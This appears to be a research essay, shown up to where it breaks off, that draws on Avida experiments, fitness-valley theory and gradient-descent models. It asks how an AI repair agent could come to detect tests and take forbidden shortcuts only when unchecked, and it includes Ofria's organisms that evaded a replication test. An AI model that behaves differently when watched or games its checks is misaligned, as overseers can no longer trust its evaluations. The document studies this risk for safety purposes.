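An Avida organism is a list of instructions together with the simulated hardware that runs them, including a processor and memory. To reproduce, the organism must copy its list one instruction at a time and then divide. Copying sometimes introduces errors, which the offspring carries as mutations. Any list of Avida instructions is a valid program, though it may be useless. An older system called Core World lacked this tolerance, and harmful mutations often drove its populations to extinction (Lalejini, *Evolving Phenotypically Plastic Digital Organisms*, 2021).

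The experiments below used a world with room for 3,600 organisms. A newborn goes into a random cell and replaces whatever was there, so organisms that copy themselves faster take over. They can copy faster by having more efficient code or by performing rewarded tasks, which are logic operations on numbers that the environment supplies. A rewarded task raises an organism's metabolic rate, the number of instructions it can run in a given time. The experimenter decides which tasks are rewarded but does not score the organisms or choose the parents.

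Researchers can record every mutation and every link between parent and offspring, so they can trace a successful organism back to the first program. This is useful for studying fitness valleys, because fossils and frozen samples are missing some of the intermediate forms.

### Playing dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, on how organisms cope with high mutation rates. A lineage can do well under such conditions by performing tasks that speed up its replication, or by having a genome that mutations damage less. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It removed any mutant that replicated faster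 than its parent and left the others in the population.

Replication rates stayed level at first, then unexpectedly began to rise. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. Organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those numbers. They appeared dead in the test, but in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors.

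Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the ordinary ones. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the rate-raising tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

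Faster replication was the shortcut here. The organisms that stopped replicating when they received the fixed inputs were test-conditional, with those inputs as their cue. The organisms that performed tasks at random were not test-conditional, because they behaved the same way inside and outside the test and did not need to detect it.

### Why the test left a way through

Lehman and colleagues do not give the order of the mutations, but the set-up narrows it down. Take an organism that replicates at a rate of 10. If a mutation raises this to 12 everywhere, the test catches the mutant and the system removes it. Suppose instead that the first mutation makes the organism stop when it receives the test's inputs. It now scores 0 in the test, so it stays. In the main population it still replicates at 10, provided those particular numbers rarely turn up there. A second mutation can then raise the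 ordinary rate to 12, and the organism still scores 0 in the test. Its actual rates are

10, 10, 12,

which is a plateau followed by a step up. The test penalised only speed, so an organism lost nothing by failing to replicate in it.

There may also have been a route without the flat stretch. The tasks are calculations on the inputs, so a single mutation could in principle produce a routine that works on most numbers but fails on the ones used in the test, which would give the mutant an immediate advantage.

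The test may even have helped to preserve the trait. If the system measured parents in the test environment too, a parent that stopped there scored 0. Its offspring could become faster elsewhere without beating that score, as long as they stopped in the test environment too. An offspring that no longer stopped there would have seemed far faster than its parent, and the system would have removed it.

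Randomising the inputs took away the cue but left another gradual route. Let s be the chance that an organism performs a rate-raising task on any one occasion. It gets through a single test with probability 1 − s and afterwards benefits from the task a fraction s of the time, so its expected gain is proportional to

s(1 − s).

The gain is zero for an organism that never performs the task. It is also zero for an organism that always does, because that organism never survives the test. The gain is positive everywhere in between and highest when the organism performs the task half the time. Even an organism that performs the task 1% of the time does slightly better than one that never does, so there is no fitness valley. The formula is a simplification, because descendants with new mutations face further tests. Mixing can beat both uniform strategies here, unlike under average reward, because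 an organism is tested only once and keeps the benefit if it passes.

Ofria's case shows that selection can produce test-conditional behaviour in Avida, but not how often it would. Lehman and colleagues call their cases anecdotes. They asked for them on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, and people are unlikely to submit a run in which nothing odd happened. They also don't report how many of Ofria's populations evolved the behaviour or how long it took.

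The same collection includes another case in which researchers left a cue by accident. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were evolving neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. Food and poison always alternated, so the evolved networks alternated between eating and not eating, ignoring what the object was. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

### Watching conditional behaviour evolve

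Studying rates and intermediate forms requires a controlled experiment. Lalejini and Ofria, in *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity* (2016), began with Ghalambor, Angeloni and Carroll's four conditions for the evolution of phenotypic plasticity. The environment must vary in time or space, reliable signals must distinguish its states, different states must favour different traits, and no single trait can do well in all of them.

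Lalejini and Ofria met these conditions with two alternating environments and two logic tasks. NOT turns every 0 in a binary number into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, while NAND combines two numbers and gives 0 only where both have a 1. One environment rewarded NAND and punished NOT, and the other did the opposite. The best strategy, which they called optimal plasticity, was to perform whichever task was currently rewarded and withhold the other. An organism that adjusted only one of the tasks, for example by always performing NAND but performing NOT only when NOT was rewarded, was imperfectly plastic.

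They also added a sensing instruction. It returned 1 if performing a task now would earn a reward, −1 if it would bring a punishment, and 0 otherwise. The reading was always correct, and taking it carried no risk. An organism only needed room for the instruction in its program and time to run it.

Each run began with an ancestor that could replicate but perform neither task. It lasted 100,000 updates, where an update is the time an average organism takes to run 30 instructions. In the baseline treatment, the environment switched every 100 updates and each copied instruction had a 0.75% chance of mutating. Each treatment had 50 runs. At the end of each run, Lalejini and Ofria took the most common genotype, tested it in both environments, and traced its ancestry.

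| Treatment | Plastic at the end | Optimally plastic | Imperfect plasticity came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 16 of 17 |
| Mutation rate 0.25% | 38 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 30 of 30 |
| Mutation rate 1.25% | 25 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 10 of 11 |
| Switch every 50 updates | 36 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 18 of 18 |
| Switch every 200 updates | 16 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 10 |

In a control treatment, the environment never changed and rewarded both tasks. None of its 50 runs ended with a plastic genotype, and the most common genotype always performed both tasks unconditionally.

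Unconditional performance usually came first as well. In all 31 plastic baseline runs, the ancestors had performed NAND unconditionally before they performed it conditionally, and in 28 runs the same was true of NOT. Lalejini and Ofria find this unsurprising, because selection can favour performing a task without regulating it but is unlikely to favour regulating a task that the organism cannot yet perform. For the repair agent, the equivalent route starts from the shortcut.

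A rough calculation suggests why the route was open. Lalejini, Ofria and two co-authors later ran a related experiment, reported in *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (2021), in which a rewarded task doubled an organism's speed and a punished one halved it. If the same factors applied to NAND and NOT, the speeds would be as follows.

| Organism performs | Speed when NAND pays | Speed when NOT pays | Average |
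|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NAND always | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| NAND only when rewarded | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| NAND only when rewarded, NOT always | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Each task only when rewarded | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average never falls along this path, so there is no fitness valley. It stays level at one step, where the organism has acquired NOT but cannot yet regulate it.

### What happened when the researchers imposed a valley

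A lineage may not have needed a form just because the form appeared early in it. In an experiment in Lalejini's thesis, the system therefore tested all offspring in both environments and prevented the birth of any with a forbidden pattern of behaviour. The rules always allowed organisms that performed neither task and organisms with optimal plasticity. Each rule had 200 runs, with all other settings at baseline.

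| Forbidden forms | Runs that ended plastic |
|---|---|
| None | 109 of 200 |
| Unconditional performers | 63 of 200 |
| Imperfectly plastic organisms | 4 of 200 |
| Both | 0 of 200 |

An organism that is never born has a fitness of zero, so these rules created the deepest possible fitness valley. Unconditional performance was helpful but unnecessary, since almost a third of the runs evolved plasticity without it. Imperfect plasticity was far more important. Without it, a lineage had to go from unconditional performance to perfect regulation in a single birth, and this happened in only 4 runs.

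The fall from 109 to 4 somewhat overstates the effect, because the 109 runs include some that ended with imperfect plasticity, which could not count once the rule had forbidden it. In the earlier baseline runs, 34% ended optimally plastic, which would be about 68 runs in 200, so the drop to 4 is still very large.

The rules applied to behaviour, not code, so a lineage could still accumulate mutations that had no visible effect, and a later mutation could bring them into use. The four successes may have arisen this way, or through several mutations in one birth. At the baseline copying rate, a genome of 100 instructions, Avida's default, would average 0.75 mutations per birth, so multiple mutations would be fairly common. Avida populations can also pass through harmful intermediates without any such rule, as the next section describes.

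Blocking half-built forms of the conditional strategy evidently works in Avida, but it would be hard to copy as a safety measure. Lalejini and Ofria could put every newborn into both environments and see exactly what it did in each. A developer who could do the same with an AI agent would have no unchecked episodes, so the conditional strategy would bring no advantage. Ofria's original test was weaker because it measured behaviour only in the test environment, while the organisms gained their advantage outside it.

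### Mutation rate and the speed of change

Plasticity was more common at low mutation rates, with 38 plastic runs at the lowest rate and 25 at the highest. The difference was borderline significant (p = 0.058). Lalejini and Ofria suggest that frequent mutations break the regulatory machinery. Some lineages in the high-mutation runs were plastic for a while and then lost the trait.

The speed of environmental change had a clearer effect (p = 0.00028). When the environment switched every 50 updates, 36 of 50 runs ended with plastic organisms, compared with only 16 when it switched every 200 updates.

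When the environment changes slowly, a population can keep up with it without sensing it. In Lalejini and Ferguson's experiment, 100 updates corresponded to about 15 to 20 generations, which is long enough for a well-timed mutant to spread. Under the slowest switching, many lineages alternated between always performing NAND and always performing NOT, roughly in step with the environment. Mutations changed the behaviour, and selection favoured whichever version suited the current environment.

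Lalejini and Ofria looked at pictures of these lineages and hypothesized that the lineages had evolved a form of bet-hedging. The organisms' genomes might have settled at a point where a small mutation was enough to switch tasks, so that some offspring would always be ready for the next change.

The 2021 experiment produced evidence against the idea that genomes in a changing environment evolve to be unusually easy for mutations to switch between behaviours. Lalejini, Ferguson and colleagues disabled the sensors in some populations and let the environment alternate as before. Mutations that changed behaviour were common along the successful lineages, because lineages that failed to switch died out. But when the researchers tried every possible single-instruction change to representative genomes from these populations, the changes altered behaviour less often than they did in plastic organisms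 or in organisms from a constant environment. An earlier Avida study by Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria had supported the idea. Lalejini, Ferguson and colleagues suggest that their sensorless organisms may have been harder to disrupt because they carried code for fewer tasks.

Something similar could happen in AI training. If checked and unchecked episodes came in long separate blocks, training could push a model towards compliance in one block and towards the shortcut in the next, without producing a test detector. Mixing the two kinds of episode closely would make this harder and favour a model that could tell them apart.

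### Once plasticity has evolved

The 2021 experiment also included a harder task. Each environment rewarded three logic functions and punished three others, and the two sets swapped every 100 updates. After 200,000 updates, optimal plasticity had evolved in 42 of 100 populations that had working sensors.

Lalejini, Ferguson and colleagues founded new populations from these 42 and followed them for another 200,000 updates. The conditional behaviour was very stable. Across all the main lineages, only 102 mutations changed what an organism did in either environment. Of these, 83 affected only behaviour in the environment the organism was not born into, so someone who observed the organisms only in their current environment would have missed most of the changes.

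In a separate part of the experiment, organisms could earn small bonuses from 71 additional functions. Populations without sensors evolved more of these functions in total than the plastic populations did, but had fewer at the end. When the environment changed, the mutations that adapted populations without sensors to it often destroyed a useful function. The plastic populations could respond without a mutation, so they kept more of the functions they had gained. Conditional behaviour can therefore bring an advantage beyond its immediate rewards, but only when the alternative is repeated genetic change.

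### Conditional behaviour with and without a branch

An Avida organism can be plastic in at least two ways, which Clune, Ofria and Pennock (2007) called dynamic and static in *Investigating the Emergence of Phenotypic Plasticity in Evolving Digital Organisms*. A dynamically plastic organism runs different instructions in different environments. Its program contains something like "if NAND is rewarded, perform NAND", which is probably how a human programmer would write it. A statically plastic organism runs the same instructions in the same order everywhere, but the sensor's reading enters the calculation and changes the result. For example, a program could always multiply a number by the reading, so that a reading of 1 leaves the number the same and a reading of −1 changes its sign.

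Clune and colleagues found that the type of plasticity that evolved depended on the challenge the environment posed. The type matters to anyone hoping to find a test detector by inspecting a system. A dynamically plastic organism has a branch in its code that an inspector could look for and remove. In a statically plastic organism, the detector is part of the ordinary calculation, so removing it may damage that calculation too.

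### How far the results carry over

Lalejini and Ofria's sensor made no errors, so it passed the payoff threshold from the previous section whatever the rewards and penalties were. The valley that a partly evolved detector can cause therefore could not arise. Evolution still had to connect the sensor's reading to behaviour, and the intermediate forms regulated one task but not the other. The experiment covers how divergent behaviour evolves when detection is already perfect, but not what happens when detection and divergence have to improve together. Ofria's earlier organisms did have to evolve their own detector, but their test was unusually easy to detect because its inputs never varied.

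Using the sensor also carried almost no penalty. Draghi (2019) notes that in nature, the disadvantages of plasticity discussed earlier could allow specialists committed to one form to outcompete plastic organisms. Beneficial plasticity still evolved in an earlier experiment by Clune and colleagues, even though their sensor gave a reading only after the organism had performed the task and risked the punishment.

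Avida's populations were small and their mutation rates high compared with microbes, and the whole population was in the same environment at any given time. Language model training differs on all these points, because gradient descent adjusts a single model and one batch can mix checked and unchecked episodes. The exact percentages therefore don't help much in predicting what training will do to a model.

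Populations did not always evolve plasticity, even when a route to it was open. The baseline runs had a perfect sensor, a strong reward for using it and a thousand changes of environment, yet 19 of the 50 ended without plasticity and another 14 ended with only an imperfect form.

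## How does an evolving population cross a fitness valley?

The rules in Lalejini's experiment prevented forbidden forms from being born. Under ordinary selection, a harmful mutant can be born and may leave some descendants before its line dies out. If one of them acquires the right second mutation, the population can cross the valley.

The simplest valley involves two mutations. A population starts as N copies of the repair agent that all comply everywhere, and agents reproduce in proportion to their reward. The first mutation builds a test detector, and the second makes the agent take the shortcut when the detector indicates no test. The original agent's fitness is scaled to 1. An agent with only the detector has fitness 1 − δ, where δ is the loss from running it, and an agent with both mutations has fitness 1 + s. The first mutation occurs at rate μ₀ per agent per generation, and the second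 at rate μ₁ in agents that already have the first.

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) calculates how long a population takes to acquire such a pair. Reproduction in the model is asexual, so both mutations have to occur in the same line of descent. The examples below use the paper's formulas with both mutation rates at 10⁻⁵ and s at 0.1. The detector either has no effect on fitness (δ = 0, a plateau) or lowers it by 1% (δ = 0.01, a valley).

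### Small populations take one mutation at a time

In a population of 100, luck has a large influence on who leaves offspring. A mutation can become fixed, meaning that every member carries it, through chance alone (genetic drift), even if it helps none of them. In a population of size N, a single neutral mutant has a 1/N chance of becoming fixed, which is 1% here.

Small populations usually cross by sequential fixation. The detector spreads by drift until every agent has one, and then the second mutation arises and spreads because it raises fitness. If the detector doesn't reduce fitness, the first stage takes about 1/μ₀ generations, or 100,000. This doesn't depend on population size, because a larger population produces more mutants but each is less likely to spread to every agent. The second stage takes about 10,000 generations.

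If the detector lowers fitness by 1%, its chance of fixation falls from 1% to about 0.6%, and the whole crossing takes about 180,000 generations. So a population of 100 barely notices the valley. But the chance of fixation is

(e^δ − 1)/(e^(Nδ) − 1),

which falls roughly exponentially as the population grows. In a population of 10,000, the same detector would have about 4 chances in 10⁴⁶.

### Large populations tunnel

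Larger populations can also cross the valley by stochastic tunnelling. Small lineages with a detector keep appearing and dying out, until a member of one acquires the second mutation. Its descendants then take over from a population in which nearly all individuals still had the original fitness, so the population as a whole never drops to the valley's lower fitness.

The rate of crossing is therefore the number of new detector lineages per generation, Nμ₀, multiplied by the probability p that a given lineage succeeds. To estimate p, suppose first that the detector has no effect on fitness. A neutral lineage has roughly a 1 in T chance of lasting T generations. If it does, it will have grown to about T members, giving about T² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity leads to success with probability of about μ₁s, because the mutation occurs with probability μ₁ and the new double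 mutant then escapes early chance extinction with probability of about s.

In the example, μ₁s is one in a million. A lineage therefore needs about a million opportunities, which it gets by lasting 1,000 generations and reaching 1,000 members. About one lineage in 1,000 does so.

If the detector lowers fitness, selection keeps the lineage small, rarely above 1/δ members, or 100 in this case. One lineage in 100 reaches that size, and it then has about 10,000 opportunities and a 1% chance of success. Overall, about one lineage in 10,000 succeeds.

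Weissman and colleagues derived a formula that covers both cases:

p ≈ [−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₁s)]/2.

This is close to √(μ₁s) if δ is much smaller than 2√(μ₁s), and close to μ₁s/δ if δ is much larger. In the example, 2√(μ₁s) is 0.002. A detector that lowered fitness by 0.0002 would behave almost like a neutral one, because the second mutation would usually arrive before selection had much effect on the lineage.

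With 10,000 agents, a new detector lineage appears every ten generations. If the detector doesn't affect fitness, the lineage that eventually produces the second mutation takes about 10,000 generations to appear and another 700 or so to produce it. If the detector lowers fitness by 1%, the wait is about 100,000 generations.

The tunnelling formula holds only for a range of population sizes. If the detector doesn't affect fitness, N has to be well above 1/√(μ₁s), which is 1,000 here, or the detector may become fixed first. N also has to be well below 1/μ₀, which is 100,000. Above that, new lineages appear so often that many exist at once, and the crossing time can no longer be treated as the wait for a single successful lineage.

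### When many lineages exist at once

A population of a million agents is above the upper limit for the tunnelling formula, because ten new detector lineages appear in every generation. For a detector that doesn't reduce fitness, the formula would give a wait of only 100 generations. That is far too short, because a typical successful lineage drifts for about 700 generations before it produces the second mutation.

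Counting all the agents with a detector together is easier here. If the detector doesn't affect fitness, about 10t agents carry it after t generations, and they have had about 5t² opportunities in total. With one chance in a million at each opportunity, the average wait is √(π/(2Nμ₀μ₁s)), or about 400 generations. If the detector lowers fitness by 1%, selection removes carriers as fast as mutation adds them once there are about 1,000. Together they have one chance in 1,000 per generation, so the average wait is about 1,000 generations. In both cases the double mutant then takes roughly another 100 generations to become the majority.

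| Population | Usual way across | Free detector | Detector lowers fitness by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sequential fixation | 110,000 generations | 180,000 generations |
| 10,000 | Stochastic tunnelling | 11,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Tunnelling, many lineages at once | 400 | 1,000 |

Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations, with 500 runs for each set of values, and found close agreement. The largest errors, about 30%, came where Nμ₀ was close to 1, at the boundary between the last two rows of the table.

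Tunnelling also appears in more realistic simulations. In *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, Nelson and Grishin (2019) simulated genes for very small proteins, with mutation rates matched to those of human mitochondria. They traced the ancestry of randomly chosen gene copies over the equivalent of six million years. About 7% of these lineages had crossed a valley that would be at least 0.36% deep in a population of 2,500, the size they assumed for human mitochondria.

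### Long valleys and deep valleys

A useful test detector might well take more than one mutation to build. Suppose it takes two, so the population needs three mutations in all. If both intermediates are neutral, about one first mutant in 10,000 succeeds, compared with one in 1,000 for the two-mutation route. If both intermediates have a 1% disadvantage, the figure drops to one in 10 million.

In a large population, making the valley deeper reduces the chance of crossing it much less than making it longer does. Doubling the disadvantage of the single intermediate on the original route, from 1% to 2%, only halves the chance.

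Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield reached the same conclusion with their populations of binary strings. The waiting time for a crossing rose roughly exponentially with the width of the valley, but only as a power of the logarithm of its depth. If a population had no level path out, it was most likely to leave where the valley was narrowest, even if another crossing was shallower. They point out that earlier models had borrowed their mathematics from physics, where a particle has to climb over an energy barrier and the barrier's height matters most. Only a rare lineage has to cross a fitness valley, but those models assumed that the whole population did.

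*How to Escape Local Optima in Black Box Optimisation* (Oliveto, Paixão and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar contrast between search algorithms. It compares three algorithms that each keep one candidate solution, a string of n bits. One of them, the (1+1) EA, flips each bit with probability 1/n and rejects the result if it is worse. It can't enter a valley, so it has to jump across in one step. With 100 bits, the chance of flipping exactly the right three is about 4 in 10 million per attempt, and for the right four it is about 4 in a billion. The running time therefore depends mainly on the valley's length.

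The other two algorithms flip one bit at a time and sometimes accept a loss of fitness. The Metropolis algorithm accepts a loss of size x with probability e^(−αx), so a larger α makes it less likely to accept losses. These probabilities multiply on the way down, so three losses of 2 and six losses of 1 both have a combined acceptance probability of e^(−6α). The valley's total depth therefore matters most. The third algorithm comes from population genetics and gives similar results. It treats a population as a single genotype and accepts each mutation with the probability that it would become fixed.

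The two sets of findings are compatible. A valley's depth matters most when the current solution has to move down into it, as in the Metropolis algorithm and in a small population under sequential fixation. If the current solution stays where it is and rare variants cross instead, the valley's length matters most. Gradient descent also moves a single model, but it follows slopes, and the next section considers whether noise in those slopes can carry the model down into a valley.

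### Easier gains get in the way

Easier gains, such as better honest repairs, may compete with the valley crossing, a possibility this section has so far left out. In *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, Ian Ochs and Michael Desai assume that the two routes exclude each other, so a population that takes the easier gain can't go on to the fitter pair of mutations.

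In the model, populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate gain. Suppose the easy mutation increases fitness by 0.05, the pair increases it by 0.1, the intermediate is neutral, and all mutation rates are 10⁻⁵. A population of 100 then ends up with the better pair about 9% of the time, and a population of 400 about 2.5% of the time. By a rough calculation, the figure is below 1% for a population of 10,000 but about a quarter for a population of a million.

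The chance falls at first because a neutral intermediate is less likely to become fixed in a larger population, while the easy mutation spreads as reliably as before. It rises again because even a helpful mutation takes time to spread. In a population of a million, the easy mutation takes around 170 generations to reach half of the agents, and over a thousand agents carry the intermediate in the meantime. If one of them acquires the second mutation, its descendants are fitter than the agents with the easy mutation and can still overtake them.

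A repair agent that gets better at honest work could normally still evolve a test detector, so this easy gain might only delay the valley crossing. As the improved agents spread, they would displace most lineages that had a detector but lacked the improvement, and the search for a crossing would have to start again among the improved agents.

### Mixing and splitting populations

Sexual reproduction can combine mutations from different parents, so an agent with a detector and an agent with the behavioural link could have offspring with both. But recombination, the reshuffling of genes between parents, can separate the two mutations in the next generation.

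Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found that the balance depends on how the recombination rate between the two genes compares with s. Crossing is usually fastest when the rate is about half of s. In one example with 100 million individuals, recombination at that rate made crossing about 20 times faster than in an asexual population, while much more frequent recombination made it about 200 times slower. When recombination is frequent and single mutations are clearly harmful, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

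Dividing a population into groups can also help it cross a valley. Harmful mutations can become fixed in small groups, and migrants from a group that has crossed can spread the fitter genotype to the others. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) reports that subdivision speeds up crossing substantially only if each group, when isolated, is small enough to cross by sequential fixation. At best, the divided population crosses as fast as its fastest group.

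### Valleys that come and go

An intermediate that is worse on average may still do well some of the time. Esser and Kraut (2025), in *Crossing a Fitness Valley in a Changing Environment*, proved theorems about populations whose environment changes in a regular cycle. They first considered a strict valley, where every intermediate is unfit in every phase. In that case, a changing environment does little to help the population cross. The crossing rate is a weighted average of the rates in each phase, counting only the moments when a newly arrived fit mutant could survive until the next good phase.

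They then allowed one intermediate a "pit stop", a phase in which it is fitter than the original type even though its average fitness is still lower. The intermediate can multiply during this phase, which gives it many more chances to produce the next mutation before it dies out and speeds up the crossing considerably. The most likely crossings begin with an intermediate that arises right at the start of the phase, because it has the longest time to multiply.

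An agent that acts on the 70% accurate detector from the reward model, for example, scores −0.10, against 0 for uniform compliance, but would score +0.20 if the penalty were 1 instead of 3. If training alternates between 60 generations at the higher penalty and 20 at the lower one, the agent averages −0.025, so there is still a valley on average. But if the scores were growth rates, the number of these agents would grow about 55-fold in each low-penalty phase before shrinking about 400-fold in the high-penalty phase. At the peak, a mutation that improves the detector to 90% could occur in about 55 times as many agents as at the start of the low-penalty phase, and an agent with that detector would beat both uniform strategies in both phases.

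That example is only a loose application of the theorem, which describes the limit of very large populations and rare mutations. Esser and Kraut also assume only two phases, with the original type equally numerous in both and the final mutant fit in both. Each phase has to be long enough for the population to settle, but much shorter than the time a fit mutant needs to take over.

### One large step, then small ones

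A population can also avoid a valley if a single mutation carries it most of the way across. The standard biological example is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species resembles a harmful one that predators have learned to avoid. A slight change towards the harmful species' colours might make the harmless species more conspicuous without fooling predators. One explanation is that a mutation with a large effect first produces a rough likeness that deters some predators, and smaller mutations then refine it.

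If one change gave the repair agent a detector above the 75% break-even accuracy and linked its behaviour to it, the agent's score would rise immediately, and every later improvement in the detector would raise the score further. The agent would skip the valley below 75%. How likely this is depends on how many changes separate the agent from a good detector. An agent that already recognises tests for some other reason only needs to link its behaviour to that recognition.

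### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

In Avida, researchers can also undo a recorded mutation to see whether later gains depended on it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied how digital organisms evolved EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of bits and returns a 1 wherever they agree. EQU was the hardest of nine rewarded functions, and performing it multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, compared with 2 for the simplest functions.

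EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In the one the researchers examined most closely, it appeared at the 111th mutational step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 were neutral. The 110th step destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simple functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, but one more mutation in their line produced EQU.

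When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism lost the function, so the mutation was not just a passenger that happened to precede a lucky one. This lineage had therefore crossed a deep valley by tunnelling, with an intermediate that never numbered more than two individuals.

In the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful in five cases, and EQU depended on it in three of those. Most populations therefore didn't need a harmful step at that point, although this test doesn't cover the dozens of earlier mutations. Rewards for simpler functions also helped. The immediate parents of the first EQU performers could already perform between four and eight of these functions. No particular simple function was essential. When the researchers stopped rewarding one or two of them at a time, 34% of populations still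 evolved EQU.

Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013), in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, tested how much harmful mutations contribute over a whole run. In some populations they replaced every harmful mutation with a neutral or beneficial one. The populations without this restriction reached much higher fitness. The restriction was broader than Lalejini's rules, which blocked particular behaviours, because it blocked every downward step.

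They then went through the line of descent of the most successful genotype in each unrestricted population and undid the harmful mutations one at a time to see what would have happened without each. Covert reports in a blog post about the work that 50 populations, each evolving for 45,000 generations, yielded only 36 harmful mutations that later combined with another mutation to give a net benefit and open the way to further gains. Only 11 of the 36, about one for every 200,000 generations, proved necessary for the population's continued evolution. Without them, evolution stalled, possibly for a very long time.

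These experiments show that asexual populations can cross valleys, and that a rare crossing can determine where a population ends up. They also suggest that valleys are still an obstacle, since most harmful mutations did not lead to a crossing and nobody could have predicted which ones would.

### Populations of models selected by alignment tests

People already select among AI models in a way that resembles evolution. Developers build new models from the code, data and weights of successful ones, and models that do well on tests are more likely to have successors. Eicher (2026) simulates this process in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal (how good it looks on a test) and a true value (how much good it does in the world). Models with better test results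 leave more copies. A belief is deceptive if it looks good on the test but does harm.

The outcome depended mainly on how closely the two numbers were correlated. With no correlation, about 25% of beliefs would be deceptive at the start, and 35% were deceptive after selection. With a perfect correlation, none were deceptive. Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters representing benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs. When only a tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of those in the final population were deceptive, though some of these may have come from the edges of the other clusters.

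Adding mutation made selection much more effective at raising test scores. Under strong selection, the average score rose from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the scores; with mutation, it was slightly negative under weak selection and slightly lower under strong selection.

Eicher also tried to improve the tests during the run. Making the evaluator's judgement track true value more closely reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when used alone. Combining both measures with mutation worked best, cutting the deceptive share by about 9 points and raising true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

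The simulation shows how imperfect tests can spread harmful traits through a population of models, but it has no test-conditional strategy. None of the beliefs serves as a test detector or has a different effect during a test. Beliefs also contribute to the score separately, so a deceptive belief scores well from the generation it first appears in, and the population never has a valley to cross. Studying the route to test-conditional behaviour would require beliefs that raise the score only in combination, such as one for recognising tests and another for acting on that recognition.

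## Does gradient descent meet a valley or a plateau?

Gradient descent updates a single model, so it cannot cross a valley as a population can, with a few lineages passing through less fit intermediates while the rest stay put. If every small change lowers reward, the model stays where it is. In the simplest models of the repair agent, however, reward is almost flat around uniform compliance and rises very slightly towards the conditional strategy. Training then meets a plateau, whose length depends mainly on how much of the test detector already exists. A valley requires something more, such as a penalty on the detector itself.

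### Behaviour alone has no valley

If we first ignore the network, we can describe the agent by how often it takes the shortcut in unchecked episodes, q, and in checked ones, r. If each episode is a single choice, the average reward under the original payoffs (p = 0.5, g = 1, c = 3) is 0.5q − 1.5r. This is linear, so reward rises steadily along the straight line from any policy to a better one. Uniform compliance scores 0, the perfect conditional strategy scores 0.5, and the policy halfway between them, which takes the shortcut in half of the unchecked episodes and none of the checked ones, scores 0.25.

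The valley in the first section arose because the agent left this line. With a poor detector, it could not take more shortcuts in unchecked episodes without also taking more in checked ones. A neural network has the same problem whenever one parameter affects behaviour in both kinds of episode. In one-step tasks, only this kind of sharing can create a valley.

### A policy with two parameters

The smallest policy with a shared parameter has two numbers, θ and w. The log-odds of taking the shortcut are θ + w in unchecked episodes and θ − w in checked ones. (Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −5 mean about 0.7%.) θ is the agent's general tendency to take the shortcut, and w is how much its behaviour depends on a test feature. For now, we assume that this feature already exists and is always right.

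Write σ for the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and σ′ for its slope, which is 0.25 at even odds and close to zero when the probability is near 0 or 1. The average reward is

R = 0.5σ(θ + w) − 1.5σ(θ − w),

and its slopes are

for θ: 0.5σ′(θ + w) − 1.5σ′(θ − w),

for w: 0.5σ′(θ + w) + 1.5σ′(θ − w).

At θ = w = 0, where the agent takes the shortcut half the time in both kinds of episode, the slope is −0.25 for θ and +0.5 for w. The agent becomes more compliant overall and also begins to distinguish the two kinds of episode. The slope for w is a sum of two positive terms, so it is positive at every setting of the parameters. The agent therefore learns to use an existing, reliable test feature without crossing a valley.

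When the feature is right only 70% of the time, the best end point is uniform compliance, as before. But the slope for w at w = 0 is still positive, at 0.8σ′(θ), so the link between detector and behaviour can form while the detector is still below the 75% accuracy at which shortcuts break even. The link will then already be in place if the detector later improves past that point.

A reliable feature can also be faint, entering the log-odds at only a fraction s of full strength, as θ + sw and θ − sw. When s is below about 0.71, the agent at first takes fewer shortcuts in both kinds of episode. Its shortcut rate in unchecked episodes recovers only after it has largely learned to comply in checked ones. An observer would see uniform compliance first and conditional behaviour later, although reward rises throughout.

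### When the detector has to be learned

Now suppose the feature does not exist yet. Let w = uv, where the parameter v is how strongly some internal feature responds to signs of a test and the parameter u is how strongly behaviour responds to that feature. If G is the slope for w, the slope for u is vG and the slope for v is uG.

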